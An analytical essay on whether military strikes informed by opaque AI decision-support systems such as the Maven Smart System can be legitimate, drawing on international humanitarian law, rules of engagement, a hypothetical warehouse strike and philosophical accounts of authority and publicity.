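# Can a military decision be legitimate when the reasons behind an AI system's output cannot be contested?

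## How a strike is decided and where the AI system's output enters

Military targeting is the work of choosing what or whom to attack, deciding how, and checking the result. In a large armed force, intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders each handle part of this work, sometimes over weeks, and the pilot who releases the bomb usually has no say in choosing the target. Computers have helped with targeting for decades. More recently, armed forces have begun using machine-learning software, which derives its rules from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. This software now picks out possible targets in satellite and drone imagery, ranks them, proposes ways to strike them and drafts summaries for officers.

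An AI decision-support system gives people information, rankings or recommendations for a military decision but does not itself use force. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, use the term with some reluctance because "support" assumes that the software strengthens human judgement, when it seems to have weakened that judgement in many reported cases. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, by contrast, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the two by how a mistake leads to a death. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill at once, while one by a decision-support system kills only if a person acts on it.

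When a strike kills civilians, the force that carried it out often defends it by claiming that the attack followed its rules of engagement or that the expected civilian harm was not excessive. Either claim implies that somebody had good grounds for the decision. If an AI system supplied some of those grounds, and nobody who relied on its output could examine or dispute it, it is unclear how much the claim still means. That depends on what the rules require, who applies them, and when.

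### The law and the orders

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, including attacks. Its main treaty text on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 52, an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, so a barracks that has since become a clinic is no longer a lawful target.

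An attack on a lawful target may still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or some combination of these, that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded beforehand from the information available, and a terrible outcome does not by itself prove a breach. The rule does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. Software can estimate how many people a bomb will kill, but deciding whether that number is excessive requires a different kind of judgement.

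Article 57 adds duties of precaution. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, and must refrain from launching an attack if the expected harm would be excessive. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Lawyers generally take this last duty to apply to the crew as well. Many states read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations, which leaves plenty of room to argue about how much checking a hurried staff must do.

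When it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 applies the same presumption to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but several with large or busy armed forces have not. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. The three main belligerents in the war that began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, therefore have no obligations under the treaty itself, but they still have obligations under customary law, which grows out of the consistent practice of states. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, cites the precaution rules as customary in the observations in its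 *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, and the United States accepts the core of both proportionality and precautions. The United States has changed its position on the presumption that people and objects are protected. The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but a July 2023 revision requires commanders to presume protection unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

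Rules of engagement (ROE) are a state's orders to its own forces on when and how they may use force. They are based on law, policy and military prudence. A government that wants to keep a war from spreading may forbid strikes that the law would allow, or require a general or a minister to approve them. ROE are therefore usually more restrictive than the law, and a government can change them quickly. A soldier who breaks them has disobeyed an order but has not necessarily violated IHL, and obeying them does not make an unlawful attack lawful.

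Rules of engagement (ROE) commonly require positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that a proposed target is lawful. In an example from the ICRC, a modern system may display 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and advise hitting it with long-range artillery. The percentage reflects how closely the vehicle resembles objects labelled "tank" in the training data, though it is easy to mistake for the certainty that ROE require. The software cannot determine whether 85 per cent is enough or whether resemblance is the right kind of evidence.

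States often classify their rules of engagement because an enemy who knew the limits could use them for protection. As a result, most people who hear that a strike complied with those rules are not allowed to read them. A claim that a strike was proportionate at least refers to a public rule.

### The Maven Smart System

The US Maven Smart System is among the best documented of these systems. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, pieces together how it works from official demonstrations, press reports, a book by the reporter Katrina Manson and documents that the contractor has not published. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took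 over and remains the main industry partner.

The platform brings together drone video, satellite images, several kinds of radar data, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly units, all formerly held in separate systems. The version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. Computer-vision models, which label objects in images, search the feeds and put a yellow box around a possible target. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. In the same interface, a user can then select a detection, see which aircraft or other weapons are within reach, compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has said that this formerly took eight or nine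 systems. In a demonstration, he moved a detection into the targeting workflow with "left click, right click, left click", which Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes with evident disgust.

Some of those old gaps between systems were also handovers from people in one office to people in another. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who drove the project, wanted to go around the intelligence side and deliver AI straight to operations. His complaint was reasonable, since by his account analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. But a handover also gives somebody a chance to object, and using a single screen removes some of those chances.

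Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came later. CSIS lists Palantir tools that let Maven users ask questions about uploaded documents, build interactive assistants, and, without writing code, assemble functions that run on a language model. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) gives an official figure of about six million pages of text a day. For most of this period the model was Anthropic's Claude. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

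Accounts differ on when Claude left Maven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that users now had ChatGPT and Grok. A later BBC report, published in Spanish by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, cites several people familiar with the matter who said that Claude had been part of Maven, and in use in operations against Iran, until the week before. The Pentagon has since confirmed that it has stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*), but that does not settle when Claude left Maven. Anyone reconstructing a strike from the summer of 2026 would first have to find out which model was in use.

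The evidence that Maven speeds up targeting is fairly strong. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps used it to match, with about 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, and that another official put the number of users at over 100,000, double the January figure. These figures measure output. CSIS adds that the system can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but it cites only measures of speed and staffing, and no error rate.

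### One planned strike, step by step

In an invented case, analysts suspect that the enemy stores missile parts in a warehouse at the edge of a town. National doctrines divide the steps leading to an attack differently, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases: setting objectives, developing targets and matching weapons to them, carrying out the mission, and assessing it. The phases overlap and can return to earlier ones. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it may have taken shape well before then.

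A strike decision starts with a senior commander's purpose, in this case to cut the supply of missiles. Intelligence staff look for the places the supply passes through, and trucks that visit the warehouse at night draw their attention to it. A computer-vision model can flag the trucks. A language model can look for patterns over time in thousands of such detections, as a former technology chief of Maven told Manson. The head of the intelligence cell decides whether the pattern means anything. The record at this stage consists of reports and images, each with a source and a date. The dates matter because a fused map can show an old label beside a recent image.

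Next, an analyst or planner nominates the warehouse, or formally proposes it as a target. The file gives its location, its function, the evidence for that function and what stands nearby. Other analysts check the evidence, staff compare the site with a no-strike list of hospitals, schools and similar places, and a board or a senior officer sets its priority. The duty to verify applies most strongly at this stage. AI output can also enter here in its most heavily processed form. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of the BBC's reporting, data from Maven went to Claude and other language models, which helped to identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. An officer reading such a page may be two steps removed from the imagery, if one model has labelled the trucks and another has turned the labels into prose. If the trucks belong to a bakery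 and the page omits this, nothing on the page will prompt the officer to question the target.

A military lawyer then reviews the nomination, checking whether the evidence shows that the warehouse is a military objective, whether the ROE allow the attack, and at what level it must be authorized. The lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision. The record of this step may be a signed memorandum, or only initials on a slide or a line in a chat log. Software can fetch the relevant rules. CSIS mentions a language-model "policy library" in Maven, but it is used to help decide which intelligence the United States may share with allies, not to review targets. The ICRC holds that humans must make the legal determinations themselves, and that relying solely on one system's output to classify an object as a military objective is unlikely to satisfy the law.

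Specialists estimate civilian harm using software that predates machine learning. They enter the weapon, the fuse, the angle of attack, the construction of nearby buildings and how many people are likely to be inside them at a given hour. The result is a number or a category, supported by a worksheet. Newer systems can supply some of the inputs, such as an occupancy estimate based on movement data. If one of these systems estimates that a warehouse is empty at night when displaced families have begun to sleep there, every later step will use a precise but wrong figure.

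The package now goes to the commander with authority over this kind of strike. The ROE usually set the rank required, and a higher expected toll can move the decision to a higher rank. The commander weighs the military advantage against the estimated toll and approves the strike, refuses it or attaches conditions, such as a smaller bomb or a different hour. An AI system may have ranked the warehouse against other targets and proposed which aircraft and weapon to use. The ICRC worries that when one tool merges steps that separate people used to perform, the human role can shrink to approving or rejecting a finished plan. The log will record who approved the strike and when, but whether it also records why depends on the force and on how busy the staff were that night.

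During the attack, the crew or operator may see things that the planners could not, such as a bus in the yard, and they must cancel the strike if necessary for as long as they still can. Their opportunity to do so depends partly on how the system is engineered. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that Palantir representatives told the defence publication Janes that parts of the company's platform can be so automated that a human approves the target and the system completes the link from sensor to weapon. Weapon video, radio traffic and system logs record this stage.

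After a strike, analysts compare images from before and after, judge whether the attack worked and recommend another if it did not. A separate inquiry may follow if someone reports civilian deaths. AI can help detect the damage, but it can also repeat an earlier mistake. If the assessment uses the same database as the target nomination, a bakery mislabelled as a missile depot will be recorded as a destroyed missile depot.

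When a target appears without warning, such as a launcher on the move, the staff goes through the same steps in minutes.

### Why the grounds may be out of sight

Opacity means that a person cannot see how an output came about. In targeting, it has three sources, which require different remedies.

Most discussion of AI focuses on technical complexity. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe an older kind of tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Anyone with the formula can redo the calculation. A learned model has no such formula to inspect, only a very large set of numerical settings produced by training. The ICRC adds that such models can fail in ways that nobody anticipated in testing, and that an error in one function can cascade through later functions. It also observes that a user may be "willing, yet simply unable" to engage with the output. Researchers have methods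 for recovering some of a model's reasons, but how well they work is disputed.

Secrecy hides things that somebody understands, so it would make a simple algorithm just as opaque to outsiders as a complex one. Intelligence services protect their sources, companies protect their models, and governments classify their rules of engagement. Central Command has said publicly that it uses AI tools against Iran, but as of April 2026 it had not named Maven; Manson established Maven's use through separate reporting. After the White House ordered the Pentagon's AI office rebranded as the Super Intelligence Office, outside experts urged it to keep giving the public the kind of information its predecessor had supplied (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

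A reviewer who has both the clearance and the skill may still lack the time. Central Command says that AI has cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The 13,000 targets in 38 days come to about 340 a day, or roughly one every four minutes around the clock. That average measures how much reviewing there was to do, but not how long anyone spent on a given target, since many teams worked in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the files long before the war. The ICRC points out that armies have themselves recognised "tactical patience", a deliberate slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

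A court can order disclosure and a commander can slow the tempo. Neither step makes a complex model any easier to understand.

### What it takes to contest an output, and who might do it

A decision is contestable if someone can see its grounds, dispute them, and have the decision changed, corrected or condemned as a result. The idea comes largely from civilian disputes over loans, hiring and sentencing. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions on a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics. They found no consensus on what contestability is, but broad agreement that it exists to protect individuals and needs the same processes as a challenge to a human decision. They argue that people need a way to contest the decision and a process for reviewing it, as well as an explanation.

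An explanation of an output describes what produced it, while a justification gives the reasons why acting on it was permissible. Suppose the system ranked the warehouse first because its truck traffic resembled traffic at known depots. That explanation could be accurate even if the building is a bakery. A justification for the attack would have to be that the building held missile parts, that destroying it offered a definite advantage, and that the expected deaths were not excessive. If an agent inside the warehouse has photographed the missile parts, the attack may be justified even if nobody can say how the software arrived at its ranking. An explanation matters to a challenge mainly when the decision depends on the output for something that independent evidence does not establish.

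The analyst, lawyer, commander and crew in the chain of command are best placed to contest an output before the strike, and only they can prevent the harm. They hold clearances, so secrecy hinders them less than it does others, though a vendor may still withhold details of its model. Their main difficulties are limited time and the system's complexity. The ICRC wants them to be able to "understand and challenge" the system's output, and it suggests practical aids such as a cross-check against another source of information and enough time to deliberate.

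Investigators, courts and legislators review a strike after it has happened. They can spend months on an attack that a staff approved in an hour, but they depend on the records the staff kept. To test a compliance claim, they would need the inputs from that day, the version of the model, what the screen displayed and how the commander interpreted it. An approval log with a name and a time contains very little of this, and secrecy may keep the rest from them. They can no longer change the decision, but they can condemn it or force a correction to the database or procedure that led to it, as they might after the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

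The people harmed by a strike have the most at stake but the fewest means of contesting the decision. Lyons and colleagues cite reports that US state governments using algorithms in civilian decisions limited people's ability to contest them. The governments violated due process by giving no notice of a decision, explaining it inadequately, or providing too little information about how to appeal. Such violations give people grounds to sue, though cost, time and ignorance of their rights can prevent them. A survivor in the town knows that the strike happened, but unless the armed force discloses it, she has no way to learn whether software put the warehouse on a list, how the software classified the building, or which office would hear her claim that it was a bakery.

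## What makes a military decision legitimate

The survivor of the hypothetical warehouse strike has nowhere to take her claim that the building was a bakery. Whether that makes the decision to bomb it illegitimate depends on what legitimacy is, and philosophers disagree about this. Some judge an authority by whether people act better when they follow it. Others look at the procedure behind a decision, or at whether the people subject to a power can know the reasons for its use. Most of them had in mind a state ruling its own citizens, so it isn't obvious how much of their thinking applies on a battlefield.

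### Legitimate, lawful and accepted

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes theories that try to justify authority, meaning a right to issue commands that others have a duty to obey, from theories that try to justify coercive power. A military strike involves both. A commander who orders the bombing of a warehouse claims authority over the crew, who are supposed to release the bomb because he ordered it. He claims only power over a family living beside the warehouse, since nobody thinks they have a duty to stay and be killed. An argument that the crew should obey may therefore leave open whether anyone can justify the strike to the family.

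For John Rawls, legitimacy is also a weaker standard than justice, because a legitimate institution can still produce unjust results. Applied to war, this means a legitimate decision can kill the wrong people. The reasonable commander standard in IHL is similar, since it judges an attack by the information available beforehand.

Legality and legitimacy overlap but are not the same. Suppose the ROE reserve a certain kind of strike for a general, and a colonel approves one anyway. The target is military, the expected harm is modest, and the staff have taken every precaution. The attack satisfies IHL, but the colonel had no authority to order it. A decision can also be legitimate but illegal. David Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), imagines a commander who orders two meals a day for prisoners, to save supplies, when the rules of war entitle them to three. The order is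 unjust, but Estlund thinks the breach may be small enough that soldiers still have a moral duty to comply. He reads US military law as making no such allowance, because it requires soldiers to obey lawful orders and precedent suggests that obeying an illegal one is illegal.

The law also permits some killing that many philosophers think is wrong. Parry and Viehoff, in *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges*, illustrate this with a police officer who uses lethal force to stop an armed robbery. Nobody thinks this gives the robbers a right to kill the officer. Yet the laws of war do not forbid an aggressor's soldiers to kill the soldiers defending against them. Finlay, in *Justification and Legitimacy at War*, concludes that soldiers risk doing wrong if they treat the law of armed conflict as their only legitimate moral guide. Proof that a force obeyed the law is important, but the force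 may still have to justify its decision on other grounds.

A decision has perceived legitimacy when people believe it is legitimate. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in this sense to explain why people obey some rulers willingly. Researchers can measure this belief without deciding whether it is right. Surveys show that people can hold it without anything a philosopher would count as a justification. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites work by Fu, Xu and Zhang on respondents in China. Telling people that a policy had legal form made it seem more legitimate to them, even when the policy was online censorship and the legal system lacked rights guarantees or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment, such as being heard and meeting a neutral official, had a larger effect.

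These respondents were judging domestic government. In survey experiments with Americans, published as *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that people became more willing to use autonomous weapons when the weapons would protect US troops. Autonomous weapons are a different technology from decision support, and people can support using a weapon without believing its use is legitimate. Still, the two findings together are a reason for caution about polls on AI-assisted strikes. Respondents may approve because the strike sounds rule-bound or because it keeps their own side safe, and neither reason depends on whether anyone could have disputed the target.

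### Raz and authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Joseph Raz asks how it could ever be justified to subject one's will to another person's. He argues that authority is legitimate when it helps the people under it do what they already had reason to do, a view he calls the service conception. Its central claim, the "normal justification thesis", is that one person normally has authority over another if the second is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by treating the first person's directives as binding than by trying to work out those reasons himself.

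Raz holds that a binding directive is a reason for action that also replaces some of a person's other reasons. A pilot ordered to hold fire is not meant to weigh the order against his own estimate of the target's value, because headquarters already weighed that value when it gave the order. Parry and Viehoff list four ways in which following an authority can help: it coordinates people, saves them the time and effort of deliberating, gives them the benefit of expertise, and keeps their own biases out of the decision. A bomber crew plausibly gains in all four ways. It has seen only a fraction of the intelligence, has little time, and may be frightened.

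*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out two further conditions. First, getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself, as it surely does when choosing whom to bomb. Second, the authority's commands must come from its own attempt to assess the reasons that apply to its subjects, a condition Raz calls the dependence thesis. The commander may use software to help him find out whether the warehouse holds missile parts. But if he signs whatever is at the top of the list, he has made no such attempt, and his order would fail the second condition even if the list happened to be right.

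Kirby separates practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, from theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe. A decision-support system issues no orders, so its output can have at most theoretical authority. It may give the commander reason to believe that the trucks carry missile parts. Raz's test applies to the order the commander then gives, and to the output only by analogy.

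The test is comparative, so it tolerates mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crew choosing its own targets would attack the wrong one 10 times in every 100, while a crew that always follows the targeting cell would do so four times. Following the cell is then the better policy, and the cell's directives bind the crew even in the four bad cases, provided the crew cannot tell which ones they are. Because the reasons that matter concern the cell as a whole, no one has to explain any particular target to the crew.

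Parry and Viehoff think this standard is too low. They argue that an authority's directives do not bind someone who, even with the failings that made her need guidance, could adopt a still better way of doing what morality requires. Suppose the crew could follow the cell except when the crew's own sensors show civilians in the yard, and that this policy would produce only two wrong attacks in 100. The crew would then have no duty to obey unconditionally, even though doing so would still be better than acting on its own judgment. If the crew was too panicky to apply the exception reliably, it could not really adopt the better policy, and it would again have a duty to obey unconditionally. Under this stricter standard, the soldier needs to be able to recognise when an output is wrong, which is harder when its grounds are not visible.

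In 2006 Raz himself added the condition, which Kirby quotes, that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". Subjects need not have investigated, but an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter must be able to establish that following the authority helps. For a decision to kill people, that inquiry should be a serious one. Kirby finds Raz inconsistent on whether the condition is necessary. It ensures that a person who defers still relies on his own judgment about whom to trust. If it were dropped, an authority could be legitimate even though its subjects had no way to find out. That would offer little reassurance to a crew in war, who would be killing on the basis of a justification they could not confirm.

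On Raz's account, a decision based on an opaque output can be legitimate, as long as soldiers can know how well the system performs. Whether testing can provide that knowledge for targeting software is a separate dispute.

Critics complain that the service conception justifies too much. Scott Hershovitz objects that it cannot deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator (reported in *The Limits of Razian Authority*). Rondel (2012) similarly argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that sound outcomes cannot fully explain why democratic decisions have authority. Neither objection has much force inside an army, where nobody votes on targets. A more damaging objection concerns whom the service benefits. The targeting cell serves the crew by helping it act on its reasons. Those reasons include not killing civilians, so civilians benefit too, but Parry and Viehoff point out that a permission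 of this sort does not shield a soldier who violates someone's rights from blame, a duty to compensate, or defensive force. The family beside the warehouse can accept that the crew was wise to trust the cell and still say that the crew wronged them.

### Fair procedure and the mistaken order

On procedural accounts, a decision's legitimacy depends on how people reached it. Jeremy Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to the form of legal rules, such as their clarity and generality, and too little to what happens in a courtroom. He thinks the rule of law also requires that a person facing a penalty gets a hearing before an impartial tribunal, can confront the evidence and argue back, and receives reasons that respond to the argument. In his view, governing people by law means treating them as having their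 own view of how the rules apply to them.

Taken literally, this standard would make every airstrike illegitimate, even one planned without AI, because the people targeted get no hearing beforehand. Either the account does not apply in combat, or some other part of the process has to stand in for the absent party. IHL comes closest to the first option, since it regulates attacks without giving the people under them any right to be heard beforehand. Its one small element of notice is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Such a warning is an instruction to leave, without reasons or a chance to reply.

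Estlund applies a version of proceduralism to soldiers. He starts with a jailer, Jason, who has watched a trial on television and can see that the jury convicted an innocent man, though the trial was fair and the jurors were competent. Estlund thinks most people will say Jason should not let the prisoner escape. For those who hesitate, he adds a case in which the defendant did embezzle $1,000 but was sentenced to 20 years, when anything above five would be indefensible. If Jason may not release him after five years, then a person can be morally required to impose an unjust burden because a proper process ordered it. Estlund then extends the argument to an executioner, and then to a soldier whose country is fighting an unjust war.

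The process has this power because it tries to find the truth. To show this, Estlund replaces the trial with a vote in which every citizen, including the defendant, says whether they would like the defendant locked up. The vote is fair in that it treats everyone equally, but nobody is asking whether the defendant did it, and voters may be settling scores with a business rival. Jason can no longer tell himself that others have dealt with the question of guilt. This leads to what Estlund calls the honest mistake standard, under which a mistaken order can bind only if it comes from an honest and competent effort to get the answer right.

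Any error in the order must also stay within limits. The order loses its authority if it is not even close to what would be just on the facts as the commander states them, or if those facts are not even close to a reasonable conclusion from the appropriate materials. The person under orders may first have a right or a duty to object, but he must comply if the objection is duly considered and the order stands.

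Estlund mainly discusses whether to fight in an unjust war at all, but one short example concerns targeting. A soldier receives an order to attack a particular non-combatant whom the authority believes, "erroneously but not too unreasonably", to be a combatant. Estlund says the soldier might have a duty to obey, "after due contestation if applicable", depending on many further details. He leaves those details open, so the example offers only limited support, but it is close to what happens when a staff passes on a false nomination.

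An opaque output makes each part of this account harder to satisfy, including the effort to find the truth. A learned model might well tend towards right answers, in which case its opacity alone would not breach the standard. But if its makers had trained it to predict which nominations senior officers would approve, because past approvals were easier to collect than confirmed facts about buildings, an officer who approved a nomination because the system ranked it highly would be in Jason's position after the popularity vote. He would be trusting that somebody had checked whether the building was military when nobody had. Unless the officer knew how the model arrived at its ranking, or at least what it was trained on, he could not tell this system from a better one.

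To judge whether a conclusion falls within the range of reasonable error, a person has to see both the conclusion and the evidence, because its reasonableness depends on how the two relate. An analyst with a blurred photograph and a label that says "launcher" can compare them, but a commander with only a one-page summary and a percentage cannot tell whether the conclusion is reasonable, even if it is.

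In *The Weight of Authority in War*, Estlund (2025) lists conditions under which the case for obedience is strongest. Among them are that the authority acted conscientiously and that it already considered any significant evidence the soldier has. He suggests that a soldier may be permitted to disobey when he has reason to believe that the procedure missed something, and that the decision would have been inexcusable had the authority known it. This exception matters more in targeting than in his own topic. In 2007 he set aside the case of a jailer who had witnessed the crime, partly because nobody has eyewitness certainty about the justice of a war, but a crew can have such certainty about a target. If the crew sees bread crates coming out of the warehouse, its duty depends on whether the planners already knew about the crates and had an explanation. When the target was nominated by a system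 whose grounds nobody can retrieve, the crew may have no one to ask, and so no way to find out whether it owes obedience.

Estlund's opponents reject his basic argument. Jeff McMahan holds that it would certainly be impermissible to execute a person one knows to be innocent, whatever one's institutional role. Estlund replies that McMahan must either say that a jailer should also refuse to jail someone he knows to be innocent, or explain why death makes the difference. Estlund admitted in 2025 that neither side's intuition refutes the other's. In *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism*, Venezia and Sánchez Brígido (2023) argue that Estlund has no adequate way to distinguish seriously wrong orders that are binding from those that are not.

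The most important objection for AI-assisted strikes concerns the victims. The convict lives under the court that sentenced him, so perhaps he too has a duty to accept its honest mistakes. Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, points out that people in an attacked country have no such duty, because they were never subject to the attacking state's authority. No procedure, however careful, can remove their right not to be killed. This does not prove that the soldier must disobey, and Renzo does not think it does, but the soldier's case lacks the relationship between victim and authority that made the jailer's case persuasive.

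Renzo's view lies between obedience and private judgment. When a legitimate state gives an order, the presumption is that the soldier should let his superiors judge its merits. He may reconsider them himself once he is justified in believing, and sufficiently confident, that his superiors have made a mistake. Ordinarily, an occasional quick check is enough. But if an authority is prone to error and its errors could be grave, he has a duty to scrutinise it actively, and the more likely and serious a mistake is, the more he must scrutinise it.

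On Renzo's view, a soldier who cannot see the grounds for an order will rarely become confident that they are wrong, so the presumption in favour of obeying will usually stand. Taken alone, this presumption would let a force benefit from hiding its reasons. But soldiers also owe it to the people they might kill to scrutinise their orders, and a force that makes scrutiny impossible prevents them from doing so. The more sensible reading is that such a force weakens its own claim to obedience, though this extends Renzo's argument beyond the orders to go to war that he discusses.

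Whether a decision is legitimate does not determine who is to blame for it. Christopher Kutz distinguishes whether a soldier was rationally justified in following a mistaken order from whether he had a duty to follow it, whether he is culpable, and whether a court could rightly punish him. A crew misled by its own headquarters may be blameless for carrying out an illegitimate decision.

### Reasons open to the people under the power

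Publicity, in political philosophy, is the requirement that people can know the reasons for the power they live under. It became prominent in debates about AI because software can produce good decisions that the people affected cannot understand. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher adopted A. Aneesh's term "algocracy" for government by algorithm. He worried that public decisions would come to depend on systems that people cannot understand or meaningfully take part in, and would therefore lose legitimacy even if their quality improved.

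Abiri reports that Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari argue that a decision fails a basic test of democratic legitimacy if the public authority cannot link the outcome to the relevant facts and rules in a way that is accessible to the people affected. It is not enough for a reason to exist somewhere in the system. Seth Lazar reaches a related conclusion, arguing that people who design and deploy systems that determine what others may know or have, and what their options will be, owe them enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether the power over them is legitimate.

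According to these arguments, a decision needs a justification as well as an explanation of what the software did. To judge whether the power is legitimate, people need to know the rule that permits attacks on depots and the evidence that this building was one. An explanation of the ranking helps because it lets someone notice when the only evidence was that the building's truck traffic resembled a depot's.

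Abiri's own position is less strict. He treats opacity as a defect in legitimacy but does not require every output to be explained. When explaining individual decisions is infeasible, he accepts substitutes: published principles stating what a system is for and what it will not do, short plain-language letters when a decision has serious consequences, and a predictable way to have the outcome reviewed. He thinks a credible review includes an impartial reviewer, a timetable and a remedy.

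Little of this package can be applied before a strike. The nearest thing to published principles would be the rules of engagement, which states often classify, and a letter of reasons would let the target escape. Once the operation was over, a force could in many cases tell a survivor, with little risk, that an AI system had contributed to the target nomination, what kind of evidence it had used and where to bring a claim. Being unable to give reasons before a strike is therefore a poor excuse for withholding them afterwards.

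Abiri also means something different by legitimacy. He follows Weber's tradition and asks whether the public will recognise a power as rightful, so for him a substitute works if people find it credible. He warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation displays rules and review boards that change little in practice. But a purely sociological account cannot easily explain what would be wrong with a display that fooled everyone. For Danaher, Beckman and his colleagues, and Lazar, it would be wrong because the people under the power were entitled to real reasons and did not get them.

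The hardest case for all of these accounts is a system that makes no mistakes. Suppose it has never labelled a bakery as a depot, but no one can find out how it works. Most people living near warehouses would choose it over a slow, perfectly transparent staff that mistakenly bombs a bakery every month, and it is hard to argue that they would be misjudging their own interests. Supporters of publicity have two answers. The first is that people value being treated as someone to whom reasons are due, which is true but seems minor compared with staying alive. The second and better answer is that nobody can know during a war that a system makes no mistakes, and disputes over particular targets are one of the ways people discover that it does.

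### To whom reasons are owed in war

Enemy civilians are literally subject to military power, yet they have no vote, hearing or appeal. One response is that the publicity requirement does not cover them. On this view, it applies between a government and the people it rules, who must obey its laws and may help to change them, and a state does not govern a town by bombing it. The texts offer some support for this response, since Beckman and his colleagues write about democratic legitimacy and Lazar writes about being governed. It would apply less well under occupation, where an army issues orders to civilians and expects them to comply.

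But this response makes the duty to give reasons depend on a relationship that also gives citizens other protections, so it denies reasons to the people who have no other protection. Renzo's point about authority suggests the opposite conclusion. A citizen might have to put up with an honest mistake by her own institutions because she has a duty to support them, but the woman in the town has no such duty, so a careful procedure is not enough to justify the strike to her. The attacker needs a justification that would hold against her, for instance that the building really did contain missile parts and that the danger to her was not excessive.

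Having a justification that could be defended to someone, though, is different from telling her what it is. Surgeons owe an unconscious patient good reasons for operating, even though she cannot yet hear them. An attacker in wartime may also owe a civilian reasons that it could defend to her, even if secrecy excuses it from stating them at the time. But an attacker that never has to state its reasons to anyone will find it easy to believe that it has them. Someone else must therefore ask for those reasons on the civilian's behalf, whether soldiers, the attacking state's citizens or later reviewers.

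Soldiers are owed reasons in their own right, since they are the ones told to kill. On Estlund's argument, their duty to obey depends on conditions that they have to assess for themselves. They could also stand in for civilians, because they hold the clearances and can act before the bomb falls, but in that role they have a conflict of interest. Delaying a strike to argue about what is in a warehouse may get a friend on the ground killed. Some soldiers will still ask the questions a civilian would ask, particularly if their training and the law oblige them to, but it would be rash to rely on all of them doing so under fire.

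Citizens have a claim because the state acts in their name and with their money. Estlund gives them a further role. He thinks that a decision to go to war deserves a soldier's obedience only if it comes out of open and often adversarial public debate, so people who protest against a war are doing soldiers a service. Public debate works badly for individual targets, because citizens do not hear of a nomination until after the strike. They can debate general policy, such as whether an AI label may count towards positive identification, if the government discloses it. But there is no reason to expect voters to weigh foreign civilians as heavily as their own soldiers. Horowitz's respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons when the weapons would protect American troops.

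Reviewers, such as courts and official investigators, can be more impartial than soldiers or voters and can hear from survivors. But they start work after people have died, and the questions they can ask depend on the records.

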